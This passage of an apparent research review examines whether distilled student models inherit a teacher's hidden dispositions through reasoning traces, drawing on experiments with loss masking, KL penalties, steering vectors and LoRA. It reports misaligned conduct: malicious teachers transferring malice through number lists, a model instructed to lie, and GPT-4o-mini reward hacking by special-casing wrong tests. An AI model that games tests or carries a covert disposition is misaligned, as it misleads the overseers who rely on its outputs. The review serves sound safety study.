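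Developers who care about short answers already adjust the loss so that long reasoning doesn't dilute them. In *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026), models reason about a request before labelling it safe or unsafe, and the label gets its own loss term so that the reasoning doesn't outweigh it. *Balanced Thinking* (2026) starts training with more weight on the reasoning and gradually shifts it towards the answer. Both methods are meant to improve accuracy, but extra weight on the answer would presumably also strengthen any disposition that shows there.

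### Masking a trace is different from deleting it

A developer can also mask part of an example, which means leaving it in the text but out of the loss. If the trace $z$ is masked, the student still receives it as input but trains only on the answer $a$, so the loss is $-\log p_S(a\mid x,z)$. Deleting the trace changes the loss to $-\log p_S(a\mid x)$.

For the teacher whose choice of brand carries 1.76 nats, the evidence that the loss covers depends on where the teacher makes that choice:

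| What the student trains on | Brand chosen in the trace | Brand chosen only in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Answer, trace deleted | 1.76 nats | 1.76 nats |
| Answer, trace masked | 0 | 1.76 nats |
| Trace, answer masked | 1.76 nats | 0 |
| Trace and answer | 1.76 nats | 1.76 nats |

If the trace has already settled on a brand, the answer is predictable from the trace, so masking the trace from the loss leaves nothing to learn about the preference. If the teacher chooses the brand only in the answer, masking the trace keeps the evidence of the preference and stops the trace tokens from diluting it.

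In *Rethinking Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Shi, Kou and colleagues (2025) tested leaving the trace out of the loss on five models with up to 8 billion parameters. Training only on the answers gave clearly higher accuracy than training on the whole text in four of the five models, but the students followed the required format less reliably. For Qwen3-8B's base model on school mathematics problems, the share of outputs in the right format fell from 99.8% to 59.1%. They therefore trained on the whole text first and then on the answer. The format result suggests that whether a student picks up a teacher's habits of laying out its reasoning also depends on including the trace in the loss, although the study did not measure dispositions.

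### Small pushes that add up

Liu and colleagues have an account of what happens to a student's disposition over many updates, which they call trait-direction drift. They start from an approximation. The log-probability that a model gives to a text $y$ under a system prompt $s$ is roughly the inner product of two lists of numbers, one for the prompt and one for the text:

$$\log P(y\mid s,x)\approx\langle\psi(s),\phi(x,y)\rangle$$

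The trait direction $d$ is $\psi$ for the biased prompt minus the average $\psi$ for the neutral prompts. Subtracting the log-probabilities in the same way gives a text's preference gap, which is roughly $\langle d,\phi(x,y)\rangle$, so the gap measures how far $\phi(x,y)$ extends along the trait direction.

The student trains without the biased prompt, under its default one. A gradient step on example $i$ moves the default prompt's $\psi$ by about $\eta A\phi_i$, where $\eta$ is the step size and the matrix $A$ describes which directions the weights can move it in. Splitting $\phi_i$ into a part along $d$ and a remainder gives the student's movement in the trait direction:

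$$\Delta c_t=\eta_t\,(\gamma_t G_i+\rho_{i,t})+e_t$$

The push is proportional to the example's gap $G_i$, with a factor $\gamma_t$ that is never negative. The residual $\rho_{i,t}$ comes from everything else in the example, and $e_t$ is the error of the approximation, including the effects of the optimiser. Over $T$ updates, the total drift is

$$\delta c=S_T+N_T,\qquad S_T=\sum_t\eta_t\gamma_tG_{i_t},\qquad N_T=\sum_t(\eta_t\rho_{i_t,t}+e_t)$$

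The student must drift towards the disposition if the accumulated signal $S_T$ is larger than the accumulated residual $|N_T|$, and away from it if the residual is larger and in the opposite direction. This is true by definition, because $e_t$ covers whatever the other terms leave out. The account therefore depends on experiments to show that the signal is usually larger than the residual.

Liu and colleagues first recorded how far a single update on each of 1,000 number lists moved the student in the trait direction. The correlation between this movement and the list's preference gap was between 0.05 and 0.27 across two models and two dispositions, so the gap explained less than 8% of the variation. They then sorted the lists into ten groups by gap and trained a student on each group for 200 steps. The correlation between the groups' mean gaps and the students' drift was between 0.77 and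 0.85.

Part of that increase comes from grouping, because averaging over the roughly 700 lists in each group would strengthen any weak but real correlation. Each comparison also included only ten students, one per group. The results support the idea that many lists each had a weak effect in roughly the same direction, but they provide little evidence about the effect of any one list.

Transfer is therefore hard to measure per example, because a single trace doesn't pass on a fixed amount of the disposition. Its effect varies with the student's current weights and with the residual from everything else in the trace, and may be negative. Liu and colleagues repeated the single-step measurements during training and found that the correlation rose and fell.

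The residual can also outweigh the signal over a whole run. In the owl experiments with other formats, Python expressions had the largest gap per token, but students trained on them shifted slightly away from the owl preference, to −0.58 on a scale where the untrained model is at zero. Students trained on mathematical solutions, which had the smallest gap, shifted toward it, to +11.8. Liu and colleagues' account allows for this, but the gap alone would not have predicted it.

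Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, found a similarly weak and persistent push in a much simpler model. They trained a small teacher network to recognise handwritten digits and gave it three extra outputs that did not stand for any digit. A student with the same starting weights learned to match only those three outputs, on images of random noise, and then recognised 55% of real digits, where guessing would give about 10%. At 78% of steps, the gradient of the student's training loss was positively aligned with the gradient for digit recognition, but the average cosine similarity was only about 0.008 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). When Kitkana and Arora removed the aligned component at each step, accuracy fell to 10%, although the student matched the three outputs as well as before. The student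 acquired a skill rather than a disposition, and it had the teacher's probabilities, but the experiment shows that a tiny gradient component can cause nearly all of the transfer if it persists.

### Repetition and variety

Repeating examples makes the residual larger relative to the signal. Suppose each example pushes the student by 0.01 towards a disposition, plus a random residual of about 1. After 10,000 different examples, the signal adds up to 100. The typical total residual is also about 100, because independent residuals mostly cancel. If the developer instead uses 100 examples 100 times each, and each example has the same effect every time, the signal is still 100 but the typical residual is 1,000. Each example's effect also shrinks as the student memorises the text.

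Repetition can still help with skills. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that, for a fixed number of updates, more passes over a small set of long traces improved reasoning substantially more than fewer passes over a large set. The reasons remain unclear. Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) found in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* that more passes over fewer distinct examples kept the capability gain and reduced the transfer of an animal preference. This would fit the made-up example, but Tang and colleagues got most of the transfer from only a few hundred distinct texts when the student had the teacher's probabilities.

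Variety alone doesn't have a consistent effect either. Liu and colleagues trained some students for ten passes on the same 10,000 number lists, chosen for their high preference gaps. For other students, they replaced 3,000 of the lists after each pass with random unused ones, for a total of 37,000 distinct lists. With Qwen as both teacher and student, the owl preference was 9.2% with the fixed lists and 1.7% with random replacement, but the replacements also had lower gaps than the lists they replaced. With Gemma as the student in cross-model runs, random replacement raised the rate for some animals and lowered it for others.

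For a third group of Qwen students, Liu and colleagues made the same number of replacements but chose the unused lists with the largest gap per token, computed with the student's current weights. These students named owls 96.1% of the time. They saw as many distinct lists as the students with random replacements and trained for as long, so the number of examples or tokens could not have predicted the difference.

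### The same text under another objective

If a student took up whatever its data exposed, changing the loss while keeping the data would make little difference. Liu and colleagues tested this by adding a penalty on drift. Every five steps, they computed the student's log-probabilities for a fixed set of answers and combined them into one number, $\widehat{\delta c}$, that estimated its movement in the trait direction. The new loss was

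$$L=L_{\text{CE}}+\lambda\Big[\max(0,\widehat{\delta c}-\tau)^2+\max(0,-\tau-\widehat{\delta c})^2\Big]$$

where $L_{\text{CE}}$ is the ordinary next-token loss. Inside a narrow band of width $2\tau$ around the starting point, training is unchanged. With number lists from a malicious Qwen teacher, the penalty reduced the share of malicious responses from 29.55% to 6.45%, and the student's accuracy on the number lists stayed at 99.9%. The lists, and the evidence in them, were the same in both cases.

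The penalty requires the developer to know which disposition to watch for. Its success doesn't prove that Liu and colleagues found the one direction responsible. In the owl experiments, penalising the owl direction cut the preference for owls from 15.4% to 2.0%, but penalising a direction they had computed from shuffled animal labels cut it to 2.6%. Penalising a random direction at right angles to the owl direction only cut it to 13.0%.

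A developer who doesn't know what to look for can instead penalise every departure from the student's original distribution $p_0$. This is KL-regularised fine-tuning, which adds $\lambda D(p_0\,\|\,p_S)$ to the loss at each position. Averaged over the teacher's samples, the loss is then lowest when

$$p_S=\frac{p_T+\lambda\,p_0}{1+\lambda}$$

With $\lambda=1$, each word's target probability is halfway between the teacher's and the original student's. If the disposition raises a word's probability from 0.0001 to 0.001, the target is 0.00055. The same formula applies to tokens that matter for the skill, so the penalty weakens both the disposition and the skill unless the student learns them at different speeds.

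Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, tried this on reasoning traces. Teachers with a favourite animal solved school mathematics problems, and the experimenters removed traces that mentioned the animal or reached a wrong answer. Five student models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, trained on up to 1,024 of these traces for three passes. In one condition the loss included a KL penalty with $\lambda=1$ during the first pass, which then fell steadily to zero. (The penalty also used a raised softmax temperature, so the formula above is only approximate.)

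With the ordinary loss, the probability of naming the teacher's animal rose by an average of 3.32 percentage points, and accuracy on the mathematics test rose by 23.0. With the penalty, the increases were 0.85 and 22.2. Most of the transfer occurred in one student, Gemma-3-4B, where the animal's probability rose by 13.32 points with the ordinary loss and 4.14 with the penalty. The penalty reduced the accuracy gain most in Llama-3-8B, by 7.3 points.

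The effect was larger for a disposition that showed in nearly every word of the traces. Yanagisawa and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano solve English-language problems in French and trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on the traces. They then asked the student 100 questions in English, on topics such as arithmetic and how to make tea. With the ordinary loss, it answered in French 74.6% of the time, averaged over the training run. With the KL penalty, the rate was 5.5%, the same as before training. Accuracy on the mathematics test still rose from 29.3% to 51.8% with the penalty, compared with 59.1% with the ordinary loss.

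The timing of the penalty mattered too. Applying it only during the first pass kept French at 7.3% and accuracy at 56.4%, while applying it only during the last pass gave 39.1% French and 42.0% accuracy. The French rates exaggerate this contrast because they are averages over the whole run, and a late penalty can't affect the earlier part.

Averaging over the run also makes it hard to tell whether the penalty in the animal experiments prevented the preference or only delayed it. When the penalty reaches zero, the student's target is the teacher's distribution again, so further training could bring the preference back. Roughly this happened when Kitkana and Arora applied the same schedule to their digit classifier. The student learned more slowly at first but sped up as the penalty faded, and its final accuracy was 49%, compared with 55% without the penalty. Liu and colleagues found that KL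 penalties hurt performance more than Yanagisawa and colleagues did. With number lists from the malicious teacher, a strong KL penalty reduced malicious responses to 3.6% but also cut accuracy on the lists by 12.3 points.

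## What a student can store, and what it can recognise

A student may fail to acquire a disposition for reasons unrelated to the loss. Its weights might not have enough capacity to store the disposition, or it might be unable to follow the teacher's reasoning. It might also be so different from the teacher that the patterns a disposition produces in the text have no connection with that disposition in the student's own weights.

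### Room for the traces

*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin et al., 2025) measured storage by training small GPT-style models on strings of random tokens. These strings have no pattern to learn, so a model can give one a better-than-chance probability only if it has stored something about it. A model that gives a string the probability $p$ can compress it to $-\log_2 p$ bits, and the number of bits saved compared with chance is the number stored. As the researchers added strings, the total stored rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the numerical precision of the weights raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

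In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) applied the same method to LoRA adapters on frozen models. The adapters stored between 2.0 and 3.4 bits per trainable parameter on a tiny model, and between 2.0 and 2.5 on two Qwen2.5 models. Most of these measurements were still rising slowly when training stopped, so they are lower bounds.

To reproduce 10,000 traces of 3,000 tokens each, the student would have to store 15 million bits, assuming 0.5 bits per token beyond what it can already predict.

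| What the developer trains | Approximate capacity in bits | Capacity relative to the traces |
|---|---|---|
| Rank-1 adapter on Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.2 million | 8% |
| Rank-1 adapter on Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2.3 million | 15% |
| Rank-16 adapter on a 7-billion-parameter model | 80 million | 5 times |
| All weights of a 7-billion-parameter model | 25 billion | 1,700 times |

A very small adapter therefore can't copy the traces, and the rank-16 adapter would be full after storing about 53,000 of them. The last row applies the 3.6 bits to a much larger model than those Morris and colleagues measured on random strings, and it ignores what pretraining has already stored in that model.

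Picking one favourite out of 1,000 candidates takes about 10 bits, and the smallest adapter in the table can store more than 100,000 times that much. So few bits are enough because the student already has representations of owls and of having a favourite, and training only has to select one candidate. Something entirely new takes more room, but still far less than the adapter can hold. The random network that Dubiński and colleagues used has 420 weights, or about 13,000 bits at 32 bits each, so a lack of storage probably doesn't explain why their students failed to learn it from sampled text.

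A student with limited storage would probably learn the disposition rather than memorise the traces. Suppose the disposition shifts the teacher's text by 0.001 nats per token. Adopting it takes 10 bits of storage and improves the student's predictions of the 30 million tokens by about 30,000 nats, or 43,000 bits, in total. Memorising a trace improves predictions by only about one bit for every bit stored. Morris and colleagues found a similar pattern on real text: models memorised individual passages until their capacity was full, then memorised less as they learned general patterns. Gradient descent doesn't necessarily find the shortest description of its data, so we should expect only a tendency.

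In practice, fine-tuning may use very little of the available capacity. Tan and colleagues trained an adapter with capacity for over 4 million bits on 2,000 three-digit additions. Accuracy rose from 77% to about 95%, but the adapter stored only about 193 bits specific to those examples. They also planted secret eight-digit numbers, each containing 26.4 bits, in another training set. After three passes, the adapter had stored 4.5 bits of a number that appeared once in the set, 18.9 bits of one that appeared four times and 23.8 bits of one that appeared sixteen times. The adapter had ample capacity for all of them, so the difference came from repetition. A disposition that shows in most traces is repeated thousands of times.

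### Learning the habit without the reasoning

A student with enough capacity to store long reasoning traces may still be too weak to learn from them. In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned ten Qwen and Llama models on solutions to 7,500 mathematics problems. QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model, wrote the long traces, and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct wrote the short ones. The scores below are averages over five mathematics benchmarks.

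| Student | After long traces | After short traces |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 14.8 | 19.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27.0 | 34.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.3 | 43.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.9 | 47.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 73.0 | 59.3 |

The Llama students also did better with short traces at sizes up to 3 billion parameters and with long traces from 8 billion. Limited storage doesn't explain this, because Li and colleagues trained all the weights of the smaller students, and at 3.6 bits per parameter even the 0.5B model could hold 1.8 billion bits. They suspect that small models have too little knowledge of the subject, because the gap between short and long traces was much smaller for a 1.5B model specialised in mathematics than for the general model of the same size. The long and short traces also came from different teachers, so length was not the only difference.

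*Revisiting the Capacity Gap* re-examined these experiments with the same code and data, and added each student's score before distillation, which the original had left out. In most configurations, distillation lowered the student's score, whichever traces it had trained on. The original results therefore mostly show which kind of trace lowered scores less.

The researchers then chose 15 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of varied reasoning problems, on which the teachers beat the untrained students by more than 30 points on average. They also used every example each teacher had solved, whereas Li and colleagues had kept only problems that both teachers got right. Distillation consistently helped on ten of the tasks. Only two of those ten showed the pattern that a capacity gap predicts, in which short traces work better for the smallest students and that advantage shrinks or reverses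 as students get larger. These are mostly single runs on small test sets, and the researchers do not dispute that the gap exists. But its size seems to depend a good deal on the task and on how the developer selects the data, so a small student won't necessarily learn less from a longer trace.

A student can learn the teacher's style even when it fails to learn the reasoning. Li and colleagues looked for the tokens whose rank in the student's predictions changed most after training on long traces. These tokens were mainly words such as "wait", "But" and "Let", which reflect the style of the reasoning more than its content.

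Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?*, found a clearer separation. They made teachers by blending the weights of a reasoning model with those of a short-answering model in six proportions, and did this for three pairs of models. They then trained three students with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters on correct solutions from each teacher. The students' use of words such as "wait" and "recheck" closely followed their teacher's in every combination. Yet in 41 of the 54 combinations of teacher and student, the student solved fewer mathematics problems than it had before training. (Long traces weren't the only cause, because training on the short-answering teachers' solutions also lowered the score in six cases out of nine.)

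These students learned the teacher's habit of thinking at length but not the ability that the habit serves in the teacher. This is good evidence that failing to learn a skill does not protect a weak student from the teacher's dispositions. It also fits the trace argument fairly well for one group of dispositions, habits of reasoning, which are visible in a trace but not in a bare answer.

A weak student can also pick up a hidden preference. Pythia-160M, far too small for serious mathematics, readily picked up a preference for dogs from number lists written by a teacher with the same base model. But in Tang and colleagues' on-policy experiments, it acquired little of a preference for bears from any larger Pythia model, although it passed that preference on to all the larger models up to 2.8 billion parameters. How much of a preference a student acquires therefore depends on its relation to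 the teacher as well as on its size.

### Evidence to one student, noise to another

When the student has a different base from the teacher, the preference gap that matters is the student's own. Write $P_{T1}$ for the teacher with the disposition, and $P_{S1}$ and $P_{S0}$ for the student with and without it. Adding and subtracting $\log P_{T1}(y)$ inside the average gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim P_{T1}}\left[\log\frac{P_{S1}(y)}{P_{S0}(y)}\right]=D(P_{T1}\,\|\,P_{S0})-D(P_{T1}\,\|\,P_{S1})$$

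If the student is the same model as the teacher, the last term is zero and the gap cannot be negative on average. Otherwise, it can be positive or negative. Measured with the student's probabilities, the teacher's text is evidence of the disposition only if the disposition would bring the student's distribution closer to that text.

Suppose a liking for owls makes the teacher write 347 in 2% of places instead of 1%. In a student with different weights, the same liking might lower the frequency of 347 to 0.5%. Each extra 347 would then be evidence of the liking under the teacher's weights but evidence against it under the student's. A longer text adds more evidence in whichever direction the tokens point on average, and if their average is zero, the additional tokens are noise. But a sentence praising owls would be evidence of the liking for practically any student that can read English.

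Tang and colleagues measured how much a shared base model matters when students train on number lists. They trained thousands of Pythia-160M students under many settings, along with control students that learned from an unbiased model's numbers. They counted the runs in which a student gave the teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than any control did. The gains below are in percentage points over the matching control.

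| Teacher and student | Runs that beat every control | Median gain among those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initial weights, different order of pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initial weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |

The medians exclude every run that failed to beat the controls. This hardly matters for the same model, where 97% of runs are included. When both properties differ, the median covers only the best fifth of runs, and the typical gain across all runs is presumably smaller. The contrast between 35.3 and 0.8 therefore probably understates the advantage of a shared base.

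The transfer in the last row is real, though. It rests on 5,010 runs, whereas 95% of random reshufflings produced no more than 586. A few of those students gained a lot, up to 61.1 points. The advantage also varies by model family. In OLMo models with about a billion parameters, the median gain was 9.6 points when the teacher and student were the same model, and 2.5 when their initial weights and pretraining data both differed.

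When students learned from the teacher's probabilities instead, Tang and colleagues found no consistent advantage for pairs with the same base, so students with a different base could also acquire the preference. One likely reason is that the probabilities included those of the animals' names, which have much the same meaning in any model with a compatible vocabulary. A filtered trace contains only sampled tokens, so in this respect it is more like the number lists.

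Even within one model's pretraining, the student itself affects the results. Tang and colleagues trained students from saved stages of a model on lists from teachers at other stages. The results fit well as a teacher factor multiplied by a student factor, with a correction for how close the two stages were. This predicted 90% to 97% of the variation in held-out results. Because the factors are multiplied, a student factor near zero cancels out even a very strong signal.

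Liu and colleagues tried to improve transfer between model families by selecting training data separately for each student. Qwen, Llama and Gemma teachers with a preference for owls each generated 40,000 number lists. For each pairing, the student trained on the teacher's 10,000 lists with the largest gap per token under the student's own starting weights. The Qwen student then named owls 10.4% of the time after training on Qwen's lists, 1.0% after Llama's and 2.1% after Gemma's. The Gemma student named owls 29.3% of the time after training on Gemma's lists, 2.1% after Qwen's and 1.5% after Llama's.

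A simple count of evidence cannot easily explain this result. In five of the six cross-family cases, the selected lists had a larger average gap under the student's starting weights than those in the same-family case. The students also learned the numbers almost perfectly, predicting between 96% and 100% of the tokens in the selected lists. Some moved towards the owl preference early in training, but the shift did not last. In terms of Liu and colleagues' drift account, the pushes did not keep adding up. A gap measured before training may be a poor predictor of how a student built on a different model behaves after thousands of updates.

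### One direction in the activations

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer an explanation of what the student learns and why its base matters. As a model processes text, it computes a long list of numbers, its activations, at each position and layer. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that one adds to the activations to change the model's behaviour. For a teacher that gets its liking for cats from a system prompt, they take the average change that the prompt makes:

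$$v_{\text{teacher}}=\mathbb{E}_x\big[h(s_{\text{trait}},x)-h(s_{\text{neutral}},x)\big]$$

Here $h$ is the original model's activations on a request $x$ after a system prompt $s$. The student's vector, $v_{\text{student}}$, is the average change in activations from before to after fine-tuning, measured with the neutral prompt. As the students trained on number lists, the two vectors came to point in similar directions. When the lists came from an unbiased model, the similarity stayed near 0.1, where 1 means the same direction.

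Blank and colleagues then tested whether the vectors caused the transfer. When they removed $v_{\text{teacher}}$ from the prompted teacher as it wrote its lists, students trained on those lists acquired almost none of the preference. When they instead added the vector to the original model without the prompt, its lists did pass on the preference. Cancelling the student's change along $v_{\text{student}}$ removed more than half of the preference but not all of it, so one direction explains much of the effect in these experiments.

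This account can explain why some students learn nothing from another family's lists. Adding a vector for cats has effects that a reader would connect with cats, but also side effects, such as on the choice of digits, that depend on the particular model's weights. Filtering removes the first kind and leaves the second. To test this, Blank and colleagues added vectors for ten traits to Qwen and OLMo models and measured whether each model then predicted trait-bearing text better. The vectors helped most reliably with text by the same model, and OLMo's vectors made its predictions of Qwen's numbers worse. But within the OLMo family, the instruct and thinking models' vectors helped with each other's text. This matters for reasoning distillation because the teacher may well be a thinking model from the student's own family.

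A student can also learn the vector without showing a disposition. When the vectors were random, students still learned to imitate the altered teacher but had no trait to express. For four of the 16 animals that Blank and colleagues tried on Qwen, adding the vector did not induce a preference, and students did not acquire one either. In cases like these, premise 4 can hold in that the student absorbs what the text exposes about the teacher, without acquiring the teacher's preference.

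If the disposition really amounts to one direction, the student mainly has to learn how far to move along it, and more text soon stops helping. Let $c$ be the student's position, with 0 for the original model and 1 for the teacher. For small changes, the average excess loss per token is approximately

$$\tfrac12F(1-c)^2$$

where $F$ is a constant. The push towards the teacher is $F(1-c)$, so it fades as the student approaches 1, however much text is left. At the made-up rate of 0.001 nats per token, $F$ is 0.002. An ideal learner that has seen $N$ independent tokens can estimate the teacher's position with a standard error of

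$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{NF}}$$

A single 3,000-token trace gives a poor estimate, with an error of 0.41. The error falls to 0.004 with 10,000 traces and to 0.1 with 10,000 five-token answers. The traces contain 600 times as many tokens, but an ideal learner would get within about 10% of the teacher's strength from the answers alone, so the difference in behaviour between training on traces and training on answers could be hard to detect.

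Blank and colleagues did not test for this by varying the amount of text, and training often ends well before real students reach the plateau. Their Qwen student acquired a preference for peacocks after ten passes over the data, but not after two.

Skills with many parts should saturate later. If the student has to learn $k$ independent directions instead of one, and each affects the text equally strongly, it needs about $k$ times as much text for the same total error. The thinking habit that Kim and colleagues studied occupied five to eight of the 16 directions in a student's adapter. When they removed those directions, the rate of words like "wait" fell to between 0.2% and 10% of its former level, although removing random directions of the same strength often had nearly as large an effect. When they added the directions at twice their normal weight to a student that had learned short answers,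 it began to write "wait" and similar words but rarely finished a solution.

These counts are not strictly comparable with Blank and colleagues' single vector, because they measure directions in an adapter and the vector is in the activations. Still, it seems likely that a few directions can reproduce the manner of a reasoning model and that carrying an argument through to its end takes more. If so, the extra text in a long trace would add more to that skill than to a simple preference. An elaborate disposition could need many directions too, so this does not neatly separate skills from dispositions.

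### Whether the effect depends on LoRA

Nearly all of this evidence comes from students trained with LoRA adapters, and *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* argues that this training method produces the effect. Its experiments trained Qwen2.5-7B students on 10,000 number lists, using adapters of different ranks. The rank sets how many independent directions each added matrix can use. Transfer was strongest at middle ranks and weak at low and high ones. The preference for cats transferred best at rank 8, and the preferences for eagles, owls and wolves at rank 64. None of them transferred when the researchers trained all the weights. Blank and colleagues also found no transfer with full fine-tuning in three models.

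The same work found that the preference depended heavily on the system prompt. One student trained on a wolf-loving teacher's lists under Qwen's default system prompt, which begins "You are Qwen". Under that prompt, it named wolves 50.4% of the time at the best adapter rank. With no system prompt, the rate was 12.9%, close to that of students with the weakest adapters. In similar students, switching the adapter on only at the word "Qwen" in the prompt recovered most of the effect. A test under the wrong prompt could therefore miss a preference the student has acquired.

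Later experiments with the same Qwen model point to the training settings rather than LoRA itself. The original comparison used one learning rate for every rank, but low-rank adapters need a higher rate than high-rank ones. With the rate tuned for each rank, low-rank adapters acquired the preference from 10,000 lists, while the highest-rank adapter and full fine-tuning did not at any learning rate. With 250,000 lists, adapters of every rank acquired it, and full fine-tuning came close to the same level as its data approached a million lists. Tang and colleagues also obtained transfer with full fine-tuning in Pythia-160M, using plain gradient descent instead of Adam.

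So the claim that subliminal learning exists only with LoRA looks wrong, though full fine-tuning did need far more data than a small adapter in the standard number-list experiment. The students with the most room to store the preference were the slowest to pick it up, which is the opposite of what a storage constraint would predict. Perhaps a student that can change in more ways has more ways to fit the numbers without moving towards the teacher's preference, and needs more text to rule them out. This can't be the whole explanation, because the trend with rank reversed in a set-up where students learned from pairs of preferred and rejected responses.

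The trace argument is somewhat stronger under full fine-tuning because full fine-tuning needs more data. Repeating the same 10,000 lists up to 40 times helped high-rank adapters less than two passes over 25,800 different lists, so these students lacked distinct text. At an assumed 40 tokens per list, a million lists contain 40 million tokens. Ten thousand traces of 3,000 tokens contain 30 million, while 10,000 five-token answers contain only 50,000. Traces therefore give a developer who trains all of a student's weights about as much text as those experiments needed, although a million short lists contain many more independent choices than the same number of tokens in 10,000 chains of reasoning.

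## Experiments that separate traces from answers

Measuring how much more of a disposition a student model picks up when the developer leaves the traces in requires training students with and without them. We can't work out the size of the difference from arguments about evidence, loss and storage. Hardly anyone has run this experiment with a disposition as the outcome, so most of the evidence comes from studies that meet only some of the conditions for a good test.

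### What a clean test needs

Four conditions matter most:

- The traces and the answers come from the same teacher and the same prompts. Li and colleagues' comparison of short and long traces, for instance, used a different teacher for each.
- Both datasets contain the same answers. The experimenters should therefore delete the traces from a copy of one dataset instead of asking the teacher for new responses.
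- The students train on the same total number of tokens.
- The experimenters measure the disposition on prompts unlike those used in training. Otherwise a student that has only memorised some answers would seem to have inherited a preference.

An experiment cannot match the number of training tokens across students while also keeping the same prompts and answers. Suppose a teacher writes 3,000 tokens of reasoning and a 200-token answer to each of 10,000 questions. The full responses contain 32 million tokens, and the answers alone contain 2 million. A complete test therefore needs three students: one trained on the full responses, one on the same 10,000 answers, and one on answers to 160,000 questions. Comparing the first student with the second tests the claim about single examples. Comparing the first with the third shows whether traces still pass on more of the teacher's dispositions when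 the number of tokens is the same.

Each student also needs a control trained on outputs in the same format from a teacher without the disposition, because training on long text can change a student in ways unrelated to the teacher's disposition.

The ablations in *Beyond the Answer* (2026), a study of reasoning distillation, train students on the same traces and answers and change only which tokens count towards the loss. One student's loss covers only the answers, and another's covers only the traces. With a biased teacher, this design would help show which tokens the student learns the bias from. It would not replace deleting the traces, because the answer can contain different evidence of the bias when the traces are deleted than when they are only excluded from the loss.

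### The same responses with and without traces

The pair of datasets in *Conditional misalignment* is the closest thing to a clean test. The researchers used a system prompt to make one model answer trivia questions with obvious lies, writing a trace before each answer. They fine-tuned a different model on these responses, with or without the traces, and then tested for misaligned answers to unrelated questions, such as how to make a quick buck. The tests used system prompts similar to the one from training, which tend to bring out the misalignment. Including the traces in training reduced the misalignment but did not eliminate it.

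This experiment meets every condition except matched tokens, and its result is the opposite of what the trace argument predicts. But it doesn't clearly refute the argument. The teacher was following an instruction to lie about trivia and presumably had no general malice to pass on, so the student's misalignment was its own generalisation from the lies. A likely explanation is that the traces showed why the teacher was lying, which made the lies weaker evidence of a bad character. If so, the traces did contain more information about the teacher, and that information reduced the student's misalignment.

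For skills, *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) compared reasoning traces of several lengths. The student succeeded on 41.5% of tasks in WebArena, a benchmark of jobs on websites, after training with the teacher's full reasoning, and on 33.6% after training without any. Truncated reasoning led to lower scores than no reasoning, so the benefit did not grow steadily with length. The teacher's blocks of reasoning averaged about 1,000 characters, and the student scored 31.0% when the researchers cut each block to 500 characters and 26.8% when they cut it to 250, perhaps because it learned to break off in the middle of a thought.

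An improvement in skill doesn't prove that the student absorbed the content of the traces. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) trained transformers from scratch on problems with formally checkable reasoning steps. Models trained on correct traces did much better than models trained on solutions alone. But models trained on corrupted traces, whose steps had nothing to do with the problem, did about as well as those trained on correct ones.

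Traces can carry an unrelated preference. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found that an animal preference passed to students in all eight tasks tested, with 10,000 examples per task. Two of the tasks used reasoning traces. However, the tasks differed in both questions and length, so comparing them can't isolate what the traces added.

### Identical text, opposite effects

The best evidence that traces carry dispositions through their content comes from the post *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*. Reward hacking means gaming the measure of success instead of doing the task. The task was to write a short program, and the prompt included tests, one of which was wrong. A model could hack by adding a special case to pass that test.

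The experimenters had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini solve these problems under a system prompt urging it to pass the tests even by cheating. It cheated 28% of the time. They then sampled ten responses per problem, kept only honest solutions and checked many of them by hand, which left 146 responses. Filtering by outcome removed some traces but didn't change the text of the rest.

They fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on these responses with and without the system prompt that encouraged hacking. The model trained with the prompt hacked less afterwards on new problems of the same kind, while the model trained without it hacked more, although every solution it had trained on was honest.

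Both students trained on the same traces and answers, so the number of tokens can't explain why one hacked more and the other less. They differed in what they had to learn to make the text likely. When the system prompt is present, it already accounts for any talk of passing tests. A student trained without it has to become more inclined to think about the tests by default. In terms of the preference gap, the traces are evidence of an interest in hacking only relative to what the student would have written under a neutral prompt.

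*Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification*, a later post on the same technique, reports that removing encouragement to misbehave from the prompts before training strongly induces misbehaviour, while changing the prompts in the opposite direction reduces it.

An LLM judge found that half of the 146 traces mentioned a test case, 32% stated an intention to pass the tests and 20% noticed that one of the tests was wrong. In one trace, the model considers writing a conditional to get around the incorrect expectations, then decides to implement the correct logic first. A student with different weights can learn from a sentence like that, and the results with other models suggest that this happened. After training on the same responses without the system prompt, GPT-4o hacked more than before training. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already had high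 rates, hacked less, but every model hacked more than it did after training with the original prompt.

Hidden patterns may still have contributed. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o-mini, which had written the responses, and seven of ten randomly chosen responses looked innocent to the post's author. The students were all OpenAI models, so they may be more closely related than models from different companies.

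The experiment has no student trained on the answers alone, and it measured hacking on the same kind of problem as in training. Two readers guessed in the comments that the increase in hacking would mostly disappear without the traces, and the author agreed that this would be a valuable test. If those readers are right, the traces matter because some of them discuss hacking. Adding a thousand tokens of ordinary code planning would then have little effect, and a short answer that openly considered a hack might have as much effect as a long trace.

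### Changing the trace and keeping the answer

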